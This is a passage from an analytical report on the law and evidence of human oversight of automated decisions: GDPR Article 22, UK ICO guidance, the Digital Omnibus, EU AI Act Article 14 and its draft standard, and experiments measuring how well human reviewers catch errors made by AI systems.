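No decision takes effect until an employee approves it, so the timing is right and the employees can influence the outcome, at least by withholding approval. They have authority to change a decision if the lender's instructions let them turn a refusal into a loan, but not if they can only approve the result or leave it in a queue. The lender can fix a lack of authority by changing its procedures, and any lack of training with a course.

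The requirement to take the relevant data into account is much harder to meet. An application may include income, debts, spending and years of repayment history, and nobody can weigh all of this properly in under a minute. The lender probably fails this requirement, and if so, it is hard to say that the employees have really reviewed the decision.

The lender could reply that its employees do not spend the average time on every file. If they spend ten seconds on each of 950 routine files, they have about 16 minutes for each of the other 50. This may well be the best use of their time. But the ICO wants meaningful involvement in every decision, so only the 950 routine decisions are solely automated. The lender then owes the safeguards to those 950 applicants but not to the 50 borderline ones, who may have the most to argue about.

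### What the threshold rewards

The borderline applicants lose out because the threshold lets human involvement before a decision replace their rights after it, even though checking a file is no substitute for a hearing. Someone refused a loan may know of a fact that nobody asked about, but if a conscientious employee confirmed the refusal, the applicant no longer has the special right under data protection law to contest it. Any duty to examine the case properly has to come from other areas of law, such as the law on public officials or professional negligence.

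The threshold also gives companies a reason to involve a human as little as they can while still passing. Suppose the lender refuses 300 of its 1,000 applicants each day, one in ten of those contests the refusal, and each challenge takes half an hour. The lender then has three broad options:

| What the lender does | Staff time per day | What the applicant gets |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every result after ten seconds | Under 3 hours | No safeguards, if the regulator accepts this as involvement |
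| Automates fully and handles challenges | 15 hours | The safeguards |
| Spends ten minutes on every file | About 167 hours, or 21 employees | A careful review, but no safeguards |

The lender will prefer ten-second approvals if the regulator is lenient, and will automate fully and deal with the challenges if the regulator is strict. It has no reason under these rules to hire 21 people. A strict definition of meaningful involvement therefore protects the applicant's safeguards, which is valuable, but does not produce careful human review before the decision.

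Under the EU rule, a company that cannot rely on a contract, a law or consent may not automate a significant decision at all. A strict definition of human involvement therefore forces it to involve a human properly, but the prohibition also gives it more to gain from faking that involvement. The UK has moved from a prohibition to safeguards, which reduces both the incentive to fake human involvement and the pressure to make it genuine.

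Companies seem to describe their systems in ways that keep them outside the rules. In its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO reports that only 1% of UK businesses, and 10% of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. It notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that many systems retain some human involvement. The ICO's own work on recruitment makes that inference doubtful. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO engaged with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many described their tools as decision support, but the ICO found that they often lacked meaningful human involvement.

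The employers took part voluntarily, so their answers cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is. The answers also don't prove that any employer was deliberately avoiding the rules, because an employer may honestly misunderstand what its software does. Either way, rejected candidates may miss out on safeguards that the employer must provide. The issue could be large in finance, where 2024 figures cited by the ICO show that 55% of AI applications involved automated decision-making but only 2% of those were fully autonomous. Humans are presumably involved in most of the rest, and where the decision is significant, the rules apply only if that involvement is not meaningful.

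A defender of the threshold could fairly say that every law needs a boundary, that companies will arrange their practices to fall just outside it wherever it lies, and that courts can check whether a human approval was more than a token, as the Amsterdam court did. But the boundary does not have to depend on human involvement. The borrower's right to human intervention under the Consumer Credit Directive applies to automated processing whether or not an employee also reads the file, so a lender cannot avoid it by adding someone to click "approve". The drawback is that the right also covers cases in which the software played only a small part and a person made a careful decision.

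### The pending change to Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would rewrite Article 22. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard identifies two changes. The right not to be subject to solely automated decisions would become a provision setting out when companies may take them. A company could also rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have taken the decision.

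The first change is smaller than it looks, because allowing such decisions only under certain conditions still forbids them otherwise. It might mainly affect how courts interpret doubtful cases, since they tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly. The second change matters more to lenders. On a strict reading of the present article, automation is not necessary for a loan contract if an employee could assess the application, which is nearly always possible. The Commission's wording would remove that obstacle.

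The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the EDPS adopted a joint opinion in February 2026. According to Addleshaw Goddard, they wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, with limited exceptions, and asked for a clearer rule on contracts. In their announcement, *Digital Omnibus*, they listed automated decisions among the changes that needed "fine-tuning" and kept their strongest objections for the definition of personal data. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) was more worried, warning that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

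Member states soon moved away from the Commission's structure. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a Council compromise that appeared to drop the structural changes to Article 22. An explanatory note from April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the Presidency wanted to preserve the prohibition with limited exemptions. The draft of 21 May, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the individual's right not to be subject to these decisions. But an accompanying recital still allows a company to automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could also take it, which keeps most of the change that would help a lender.

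The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers personal data, AI training and cookies but reports no change in approach to automated decisions. The May draft is therefore a reasonable guide to the Council's view of Article 22, though the agreed wording may differ. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

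Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl reports is due in February 2027. Two parliamentary committees published a joint draft in June 2026. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the draft largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text.

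Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's May draft defines "solely" or specifies what a human must do for a decision to fall outside Article 22. Both would mainly change what a company may do once a decision counts as solely automated. If the wider contract exception becomes law, a European lender can automate openly and offer the safeguards, so it will have less need to pretend that an employee makes the decision, and also less reason to pay an employee to make it.

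## Oversight as a design duty in the EU AI Act

A lender cannot avoid the AI Act by adding an employee to its credit-scoring process. Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, including those used in credit scoring, hiring and medicine, and a system is classified by its intended use. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission took the view that human involvement "has no effect" on the classification, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a person in the process does not change the system's purpose or the area it is meant for. The Act's rules, including the requirement for human oversight, therefore apply with or without human involvement, whereas enough human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

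The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops and markets a system, and the deployer, which uses it. In the running example, a software company provides the credit-scoring system and the lender deploys it. A lender that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

### What the provider must build

Article 14 sets out the provider's duties in five paragraphs, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows no changes to them from the Act's 2026 amendment.

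The first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Because this duty concerns the product itself, a provider can breach it by selling a system that nobody could supervise, even if the system has not harmed anyone.

The second paragraph says oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The overseer is therefore a last layer of protection. If the provider has done everything else well, many of the errors that reach the overseer will be ones the provider's own tests missed, and these are unlikely to be easy to spot. According to Leiden University's account, Melanie Fink warns that having a human in the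 loop should not become an excuse to relax other safeguards.

The second paragraph also covers risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which could matter for rubber-stamping. The definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* make the conditions of use in the provider's instructions part of a system's intended purpose. Misuse means use outside that purpose, and it is foreseeable if it may result from predictable human behaviour. If the software company's instructions require reviewers to examine every file, employees who approve files unread are breaking the conditions of use, as any provider could predict. On this reading, the provider has to design against rubber-stamping and cannot rely on a sentence in the manual. A provider would reply that misuse means using a system for the wrong job, not doing the right job carelessly. Courts have not chosen between these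 readings because the rules do not apply yet.

The third paragraph requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software company could build the system to hide the score until the reviewer has recorded an opinion. It could also tell lenders to limit the number of files each reviewer handles. Either way, the provider decides before the sale what oversight the system needs. It has a commercial reason to require little oversight, because a system that needs 21 reviewers is harder to sell than one that needs two.

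The fourth paragraph lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do:

1. understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
5. intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

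The provider must enable these things only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the paragraph does not require the overseer to do them. A provider can therefore meet this duty even if the overseer is able to override the system but never does.

The duty on automation bias differs from the others because it concerns awareness, which is a state of mind. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this duty is difficult to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A warning on the screen might make the lender's two employees fully aware that they tend to trust the software too much, but it would not give them more time for each file.

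### Two people for a face match

The fifth paragraph is much more specific. It covers remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, so these people are in the loop.

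The value of a second verifier depends on the two people checking "separately". If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. But a close lookalike may fool both, and a verifier who can see a colleague's answer may simply agree with it. Uber lost in the Amsterdam case even though it required two employees to agree.

The requirement for a second check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The rest of Article 14 still applies. Article 26 separately bars police who search for a suspect in recorded material from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on" the system's output. This threshold is much like the one in the GDPR and raises the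 same question of how much a person must contribute to the decision.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

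These duties fall on the organisation, and the Act leaves it free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. If the software company's instructions limit each reviewer to 50 files a day, the lender must comply, so its two employees cannot approve 1,000 a day. If the instructions do not cover workload, the lender can argue that staffing is its own business. An authority would then have to argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read a file. That would be a sensible interpretation, but it is not explicit in the article.

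Under Article 26, regulated financial institutions count as meeting their monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance rules in financial services law. They must still assign competent people to oversee the system.

### When the duties begin

The amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. It is separate from the pending Digital Omnibus proposal on the GDPR. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, under Annex I.

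The Commission wanted to link the delay to the readiness of supporting material such as technical standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies can plan around a fixed date, but they may have to comply before they have detailed guidance on how to do so.

HumanXAI (2026) points out that systems placed on the market before the new dates do not have to comply unless someone substantially modifies them, which gives companies a reason to launch early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 (*Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). A private lender that buys a scoring system in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without owing its applicants any oversight under the Act.

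### How effective is effective?

Fink's chapter on Article 14, published in a commentary on the Act in May 2026, organises the requirements around three markers of effective oversight: the overseer's authority, their understanding of the system, and their working environment.

The Act is strongest on overseers' authority and understanding. Overseers must be able to override or stop the system, and the deployer must give them the authority to do so. They must also be able to understand the system and interpret its output, and the deployer must make sure they have training. For their working environment, the Act requires suitable interface tools and "necessary support", but Articles 14 and 26 don't mention workload or time. Unlike the Platform Work Directive, these articles also don't protect an overseer whose manager dislikes delays.

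The markers help to locate a failure, but they do not measure how well oversight works. Suppose the scoring system gets 50 of the day's 1,000 applications wrong. The lender's employees correct ten of those errors but change five correct results to wrong ones, so 45 errors remain. They have reduced the risk a little, which is the aim of the second paragraph of Article 14, but the Act contains no figure that an authority could use to judge whether this is effective. "Minimise" suggests the fewest errors achievable, while "commensurate" and "proportionate" suggest that cost matters too, so a provider and a consumer group could each find support in the text.

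One reason to leave out a figure is that the Act covers medical software, exam scoring and credit, and one error rate would not suit all of them. Legislators who picked a number in 2024 would also have had to guess what later systems and their overseers could do. But someone eventually has to decide whether an oversight arrangement complies with the Act.

### Checklists and experiments

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect compliance testing to fall between checklists and experiments. A checklist turns Article 14 into items an auditor can tick off, such as whether the overseer has had adequate training or whether there is a stop button. In an experiment, overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately.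 Researchers can also compare designs, such as several ways of explaining an output, to find out which helps overseers most.

For the lender's scoring system, the two methods might work like this:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What a checklist could confirm | What an experiment could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Staff took a course on its limitations | The share of planted faults that staff notice |
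| Remain aware of automation bias | Staff read a warning | How much more often staff accept a wrong answer when the software suggests it |
| Interpret the output | The manual explains the score | Whether staff draw the right conclusions from sample scores |
| Override or reverse a result | Staff have an override button and permission to use it | Whether overrides correct more results than they spoil |
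| Intervene or stop the system | There is a stop button | How long staff take to stop a faulty system |

The lender could pass every item in the middle column and still do badly on every measure in the right-hand column. Langer and colleagues accept that a checklist is efficient, but warn that using one may mean assuming compliance without ensuring that oversight works. Adding more detail would not easily fix this, because there is no natural limit to what a checklist could cover, from the overseer's skills to the maximum length of a shift.

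Experiments are expensive and need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. Results from one setting may not hold in another, because watching a self-driving car for hours takes sustained vigilance, while overseeing recruitment may take training in ethical reasoning. It is also unclear whether a company should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the result is unclear. This would save money, but it would miss ineffective oversight that clearly passes the checklist. Running experiments on a random sample of the arrangements that passed would be a better way to find those failures.

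Some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. Credit has a simpler version of the problem, because a lender learns which borrowers default but never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An auditor can get around this by planting files with obvious mistakes, but this only tests whether staff catch obvious mistakes.

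Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best possible one. The lack of standards may also lead honest companies, especially small ones without a compliance department, to avoid a useful system because they cannot tell whether using it would break the law.

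### The unfinished standard

The EU expects technical standards to supply the missing detail. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that conforms to the standard meets the corresponding requirements. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

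The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is now a public draft. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* lists this public enquiry as the third of six steps. A formal vote, publication by the standards bodies and an assessment by the Commission still have to follow.

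The draft's table of contents, which DIN has also published, lists clauses on several subjects that Article 14 leaves out: how quickly an overseer must react, overload, systems too fast for real-time intervention, and the independence of people who check biometric matches. One clause covers awareness of automation bias, and another covers testing for it, which goes beyond the Act's wording. How much this adds will depend on whether the final standard requires systems to achieve a set result or only requires providers to run a test and file the report.

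The draft standard sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. An audit of past decisions can therefore count as oversight, although occasional checks do not count as meaningful involvement under the ICO's draft guidance. The lender's employees, who approve every decision in advance, do not clearly fit any of the three categories. A company that operates in both the UK and the EU may need one arrangement to keep its decisions from being "solely automated" and another to satisfy the standard.

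The standard shares Article 14's bias towards providers. DIN describes it as primarily for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service. It does have clauses on measures for deployers, including limits on the risk that a provider may leave to them. These could stop a provider from passing all the difficult work to its customers.

The drafting of the standards is controversial. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how they are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters for oversight because the standards bodies may decide what "effective" means for people who have never heard of them. A rejected applicant can read Article 14 online for free but would have to pay at least €105.20 to read the draft standard.

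The Commission's guidance is further behind. The amended article on the European Commission's *Article 96* page requires it to write guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including oversight, and on the deployer's obligations. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) leave those requirements and obligations to later documents. Guidelines on oversight do not appear to have followed by early December 2026. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has tried to fill the gap with practical recommendations in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which it plans to update as the European standards develop.

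### Is this already a dedicated concept?

Article 14 provides much of the definition and test that a dedicated legal concept needs. It states a purpose, assigns duties and lists abilities that an authority can check. Langer and colleagues describe similar requirements in Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa as less specific. The UK's criteria for meaningful involvement are also detailed, but the EU's list is in the legislation itself.

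However, the Act does not define "human oversight", although it defines "provider", "deployer" and "intended purpose". The most detailed parts of Article 14 describe a system that people *can* oversee. The provider is probably in breach if its scoring software has no way to override a result, and the lender is in breach if it assigns oversight to untrained staff. But if trained employees with full authority and good software approve 1,000 files a day without reading them, the provider may have done everything required of it. The case against the lender would then depend on the provider's instructions and the words "necessary support". The Act is therefore least precise about people approving results without checking them, which is the main concern of critics of human oversight.

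Article 14's concept of oversight is also narrower than the term suggests. The article is mainly about reducing risk, which suits an overseer who corrects errors or keeps a failing system safe. Its stated aim also covers fundamental rights, which include dignity and the right to an effective remedy, but none of the five abilities involves listening to the person affected. The lender's overseers could comply fully without ever hearing from an applicant. If lawmakers copied Article 14 into data protection or platform law as a general definition of meaningful oversight, it would provide for someone to supervise the system but not for someone affected people can talk to, which existing rules in those areas promise.

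EU product law commonly sets broad requirements and leaves the details to standards, so a defender of the Act could say that its openness is deliberate. This approach works well for a lift cable, because engineers agree on how to measure its strength and how much is enough. Researchers can measure an overseer's performance too, but nobody has agreed how good it has to be. If the final standard does not settle this either, market surveillance authorities and courts will have to decide case by case from December 2027.

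## How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Someone who reviews a machine's decisions can make two kinds of mistake: letting an error through or overturning a correct result. The AI Act's provision on automation bias addresses only the first. Researchers have measured both in hiring, lending, medicine and programming, and their results bear on whether the law can expect reviewers to make decisions more accurate.

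### When review reduces errors

Whether review makes yes-or-no decisions more accurate depends on three numbers. The system gets a share e of its decisions wrong. The reviewer corrects a share d of those errors, and wrongly reverses a share f of the correct results. The errors that remain are the ones the reviewer missed, e(1 − d), and the ones the reviewer created, (1 − e)f. The error rate after review is therefore

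e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

and this is lower than e only if

e·d > (1 − e)·f.

The reviewer must correct more errors than they create. This is hard when the system is accurate, because there are few errors to correct and many correct results that the reviewer could change by mistake.

Suppose the hypothetical lender's software gets 5% of its 1,000 daily decisions wrong. The two employees correct 40% of the 50 errors, which is 20, and wrongly reverse 4% of the 950 correct decisions, which is 38. Their review raises the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 68 a day.

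If the software company then cuts the error rate to 1%, the employees have only ten errors to find. If they still catch 40% of errors, they correct four, and wrongly reversing four of the 990 correct results would cancel that gain. To improve on the software, they must keep f below about 0.4%. The table shows how this limit tightens when d stays at 40%.

| System's error rate | Errors per 1,000 decisions | Errors corrected | Wrong reversals that cancel the gain |
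|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 20 of 950 (2.1%) |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 4 of 990 (0.4%) |

Better systems therefore make it harder for oversight to serve its purpose of correcting errors. The table probably understates the problem, because developers tend to remove the obvious errors first, which is likely to lower d too. With a very bad system, almost any reviewer helps. Michigan's fraud software was wrong in 93% of the accusations that nobody reviewed, so a reviewer would have had few correct accusations to overturn by mistake.

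The condition treats all errors as equally bad, but the law doesn't have to. The AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a face match will cause police to miss some true matches, but lawmakers may reasonably accept that to avoid wrongful arrests. Review is harder when a decision has more than two possible outcomes, because the reviewer can spot an error and still replace it with another wrong answer.

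### Professionals and a discriminatory system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports the experiment, which involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a small loan to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

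One group of 460 professionals chose without help. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers showed participants these preferences and warned them that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

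The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI they favoured neither sex, and with the generic one they discriminated against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce their existing bias over nationality.

Automation bias does not explain this well, because the professionals often ignored the advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system, but on average they earned no more with AI than without it. Their choices still reflected some of the system's discriminatory bias.

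The experiment paid people for picking good performers and never for being fair, as many employers do. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, Gaudeul and colleagues found that people put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The interviewees also wanted better guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment is good evidence against relying on ordinary decision-makers to filter out discrimination as they work, but weaker evidence about a specialist whose only job is to look for it. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends moving from individual oversight to a wider system that also monitors outcomes and gives decision-makers data on their own biases.

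A University of Washington experiment on race had a similar result. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose three candidates to interview from five, four of whom were equally qualified. When simulated AI suggestions favoured candidates of one race, participants' choices did too. The researchers simulated the AI partly because real hiring data is almost impossible to get, so nobody knows how closely recruiters' behaviour at work matches these results.

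### Doctors and language models

The AI Act requires deployers to choose trained overseers, but a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, suggests that training is not enough to prevent automation bias. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

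Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. They also ranked the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants used the advice, although they didn't have to. The trial was small, and its system was wrong half the time, which is much worse than one a hospital would knowingly buy. The trial shows that bad advice harms even trained doctors' performance, but not whether doctors improve on good advice.

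Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 736 dermatology questions in total. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA with links to its sources, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

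CORA helped the doctors, but they still did worse with it than it would have done alone. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. As reviewers, the doctors corrected 31 of its 92 errors and ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the cases where it was correct. In the terms used above, e was 12.5%, d was about 34% and f about 10%. With that d, they would have needed an f below 5% to match CORA's accuracy. The study's design may have made f higher than it would be in practice, because people who have already committed to an answer can be reluctant to drop it.

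CORA's citations had both good and bad effects. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had started with the right answer, the doctor kept it in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign citations at random. Still, a provider might add source links to help overseers interpret an output, and in this study doctors resisted errors less often when a citation seemed to support the error.

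When AI advice changed experts' judgements in a pathology study, it did slightly more harm than good. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) covers 560 assessments in which medical experts used AI support to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in a sample. Their estimates moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse. Giving the lender's employees more time per file might therefore help less than expected.

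Experience only partly protects people from following a machine's mistakes. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Requiring very experienced readers would have more than doubled accuracy in these cases compared with using inexperienced ones, but more than half of the readings would still have been wrong.

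### From the 2024 baseline to 2026

Single experiments can mislead, so reviews that pool many of them show the general pattern better. The usual reference is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. A difference of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

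The results depended mostly on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the findings are relevant to keeping a human in the loop.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research team, both using an AI that was 73% accurate. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, less than the AI achieved alone. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the difference came from the people using it. To cut errors from 27% to 10% in the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes, even if they never changed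 a correct answer to a wrong one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 review found no average loss or gain in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. This left open the possibility that newer systems, or better ways of working with them, had solved the problem.

The update makes that unlikely. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35, a somewhat larger gap than in 2024. The tasks and systems differed between the reviews, so the larger gap does not prove that the problem is growing.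 AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the main result is hard to dismiss because it appeared again in a nearly separate set of studies.

Clinical trials show how the gap arises when the AI is strong. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues was more encouraging, finding that AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own view, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). But the trial did not show that doctors with AI were better than the AI alone.

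People also discount good advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes the same pattern in baggage screening and face matching. It suggests that people who are legally responsible for a decision feel a need to do more than approve the machine's answer. If so, a legal duty to exercise judgement may raise f. An employer who responds to automation bias by telling staff to be more sceptical could raise both d and f, and the increase in f matters more when the system is accurate. Ben Green's argument against relying on human oversight in public policy draws on this kind of evidence.

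### When people do help

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible check, and sometimes contained a defect that passed every check. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, while remaining highly confident. Many had performed generic checks that could not have revealed the problem. A regulator who relies on a log of clicks and checks, or on a reviewer's own account, could therefore mistake inadequate oversight for careful oversight.

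A better display does not necessarily make people more accurate at catching a machine's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

Warnings about a particular case seem more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. The half who also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. But three other language models produced the ratings, so part of the error detection was no longer human. A hospital might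 reasonably ask whether the physicians added anything to what those models had found.

People can also help when they look at a problem differently from the machine. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes laboratory experiments in which a scientist supervised a team of AI agents. The scientist detected 12% of the specialised agents' errors in each of two experiments and 26% in a third. These shares are low, but the catches were useful. The agents mostly diagnosed problems through code and logs, whereas the scientist noticed that measurements still lay on a 0.05 mm grid when the settings allowed steps of 0.01 mm. An agent then found and fixed the fault in the code.

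Dividing the work between people and AI may be better than having a person recheck all of it. In the 2026 meta-analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this correlation may reflect other features of those studies. One way to divide the work is to send people only the cases where the AI's confidence is low. This depends on its confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong. In an experiment reported in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), every AI had 66% accuracy, but people were more likely to improve on an AI whose confidence tracked whether it was right.

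Suppose the lender's software flags 100 of the day's 1,000 applications as uncertain, and these contain 30 of the day's 50 errors. The employees review only the flagged files, and they still correct 40% of the errors they see (d) and wrongly change 4% of the correct decisions (f). They correct 12 errors and create about three, so the daily total falls from 50 to 41. When they reviewed every file with the same skill, the total rose to 68. They also have almost ten minutes for each flagged file, which should make their reviews more accurate.

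The law does not clearly favour having staff review only 100 of 1,000 loan applications. In the UK, the lender would owe the safeguards for automated decisions to the 900 applicants whose files nobody reviewed. It could avoid those safeguards by reviewing all 1,000 files properly, even if it made more mistakes as a result. A law meant to reduce errors should let companies concentrate their reviewers on the cases where they help.

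Flagging uncertain cases for review has a limit, because cases that are hard for the software may also be hard for people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 test questions on which an AI had low confidence. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Reviewers of uncertain cases therefore need something to base their decisions on besides the output they are checking.

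### Twelve mistaken assumptions

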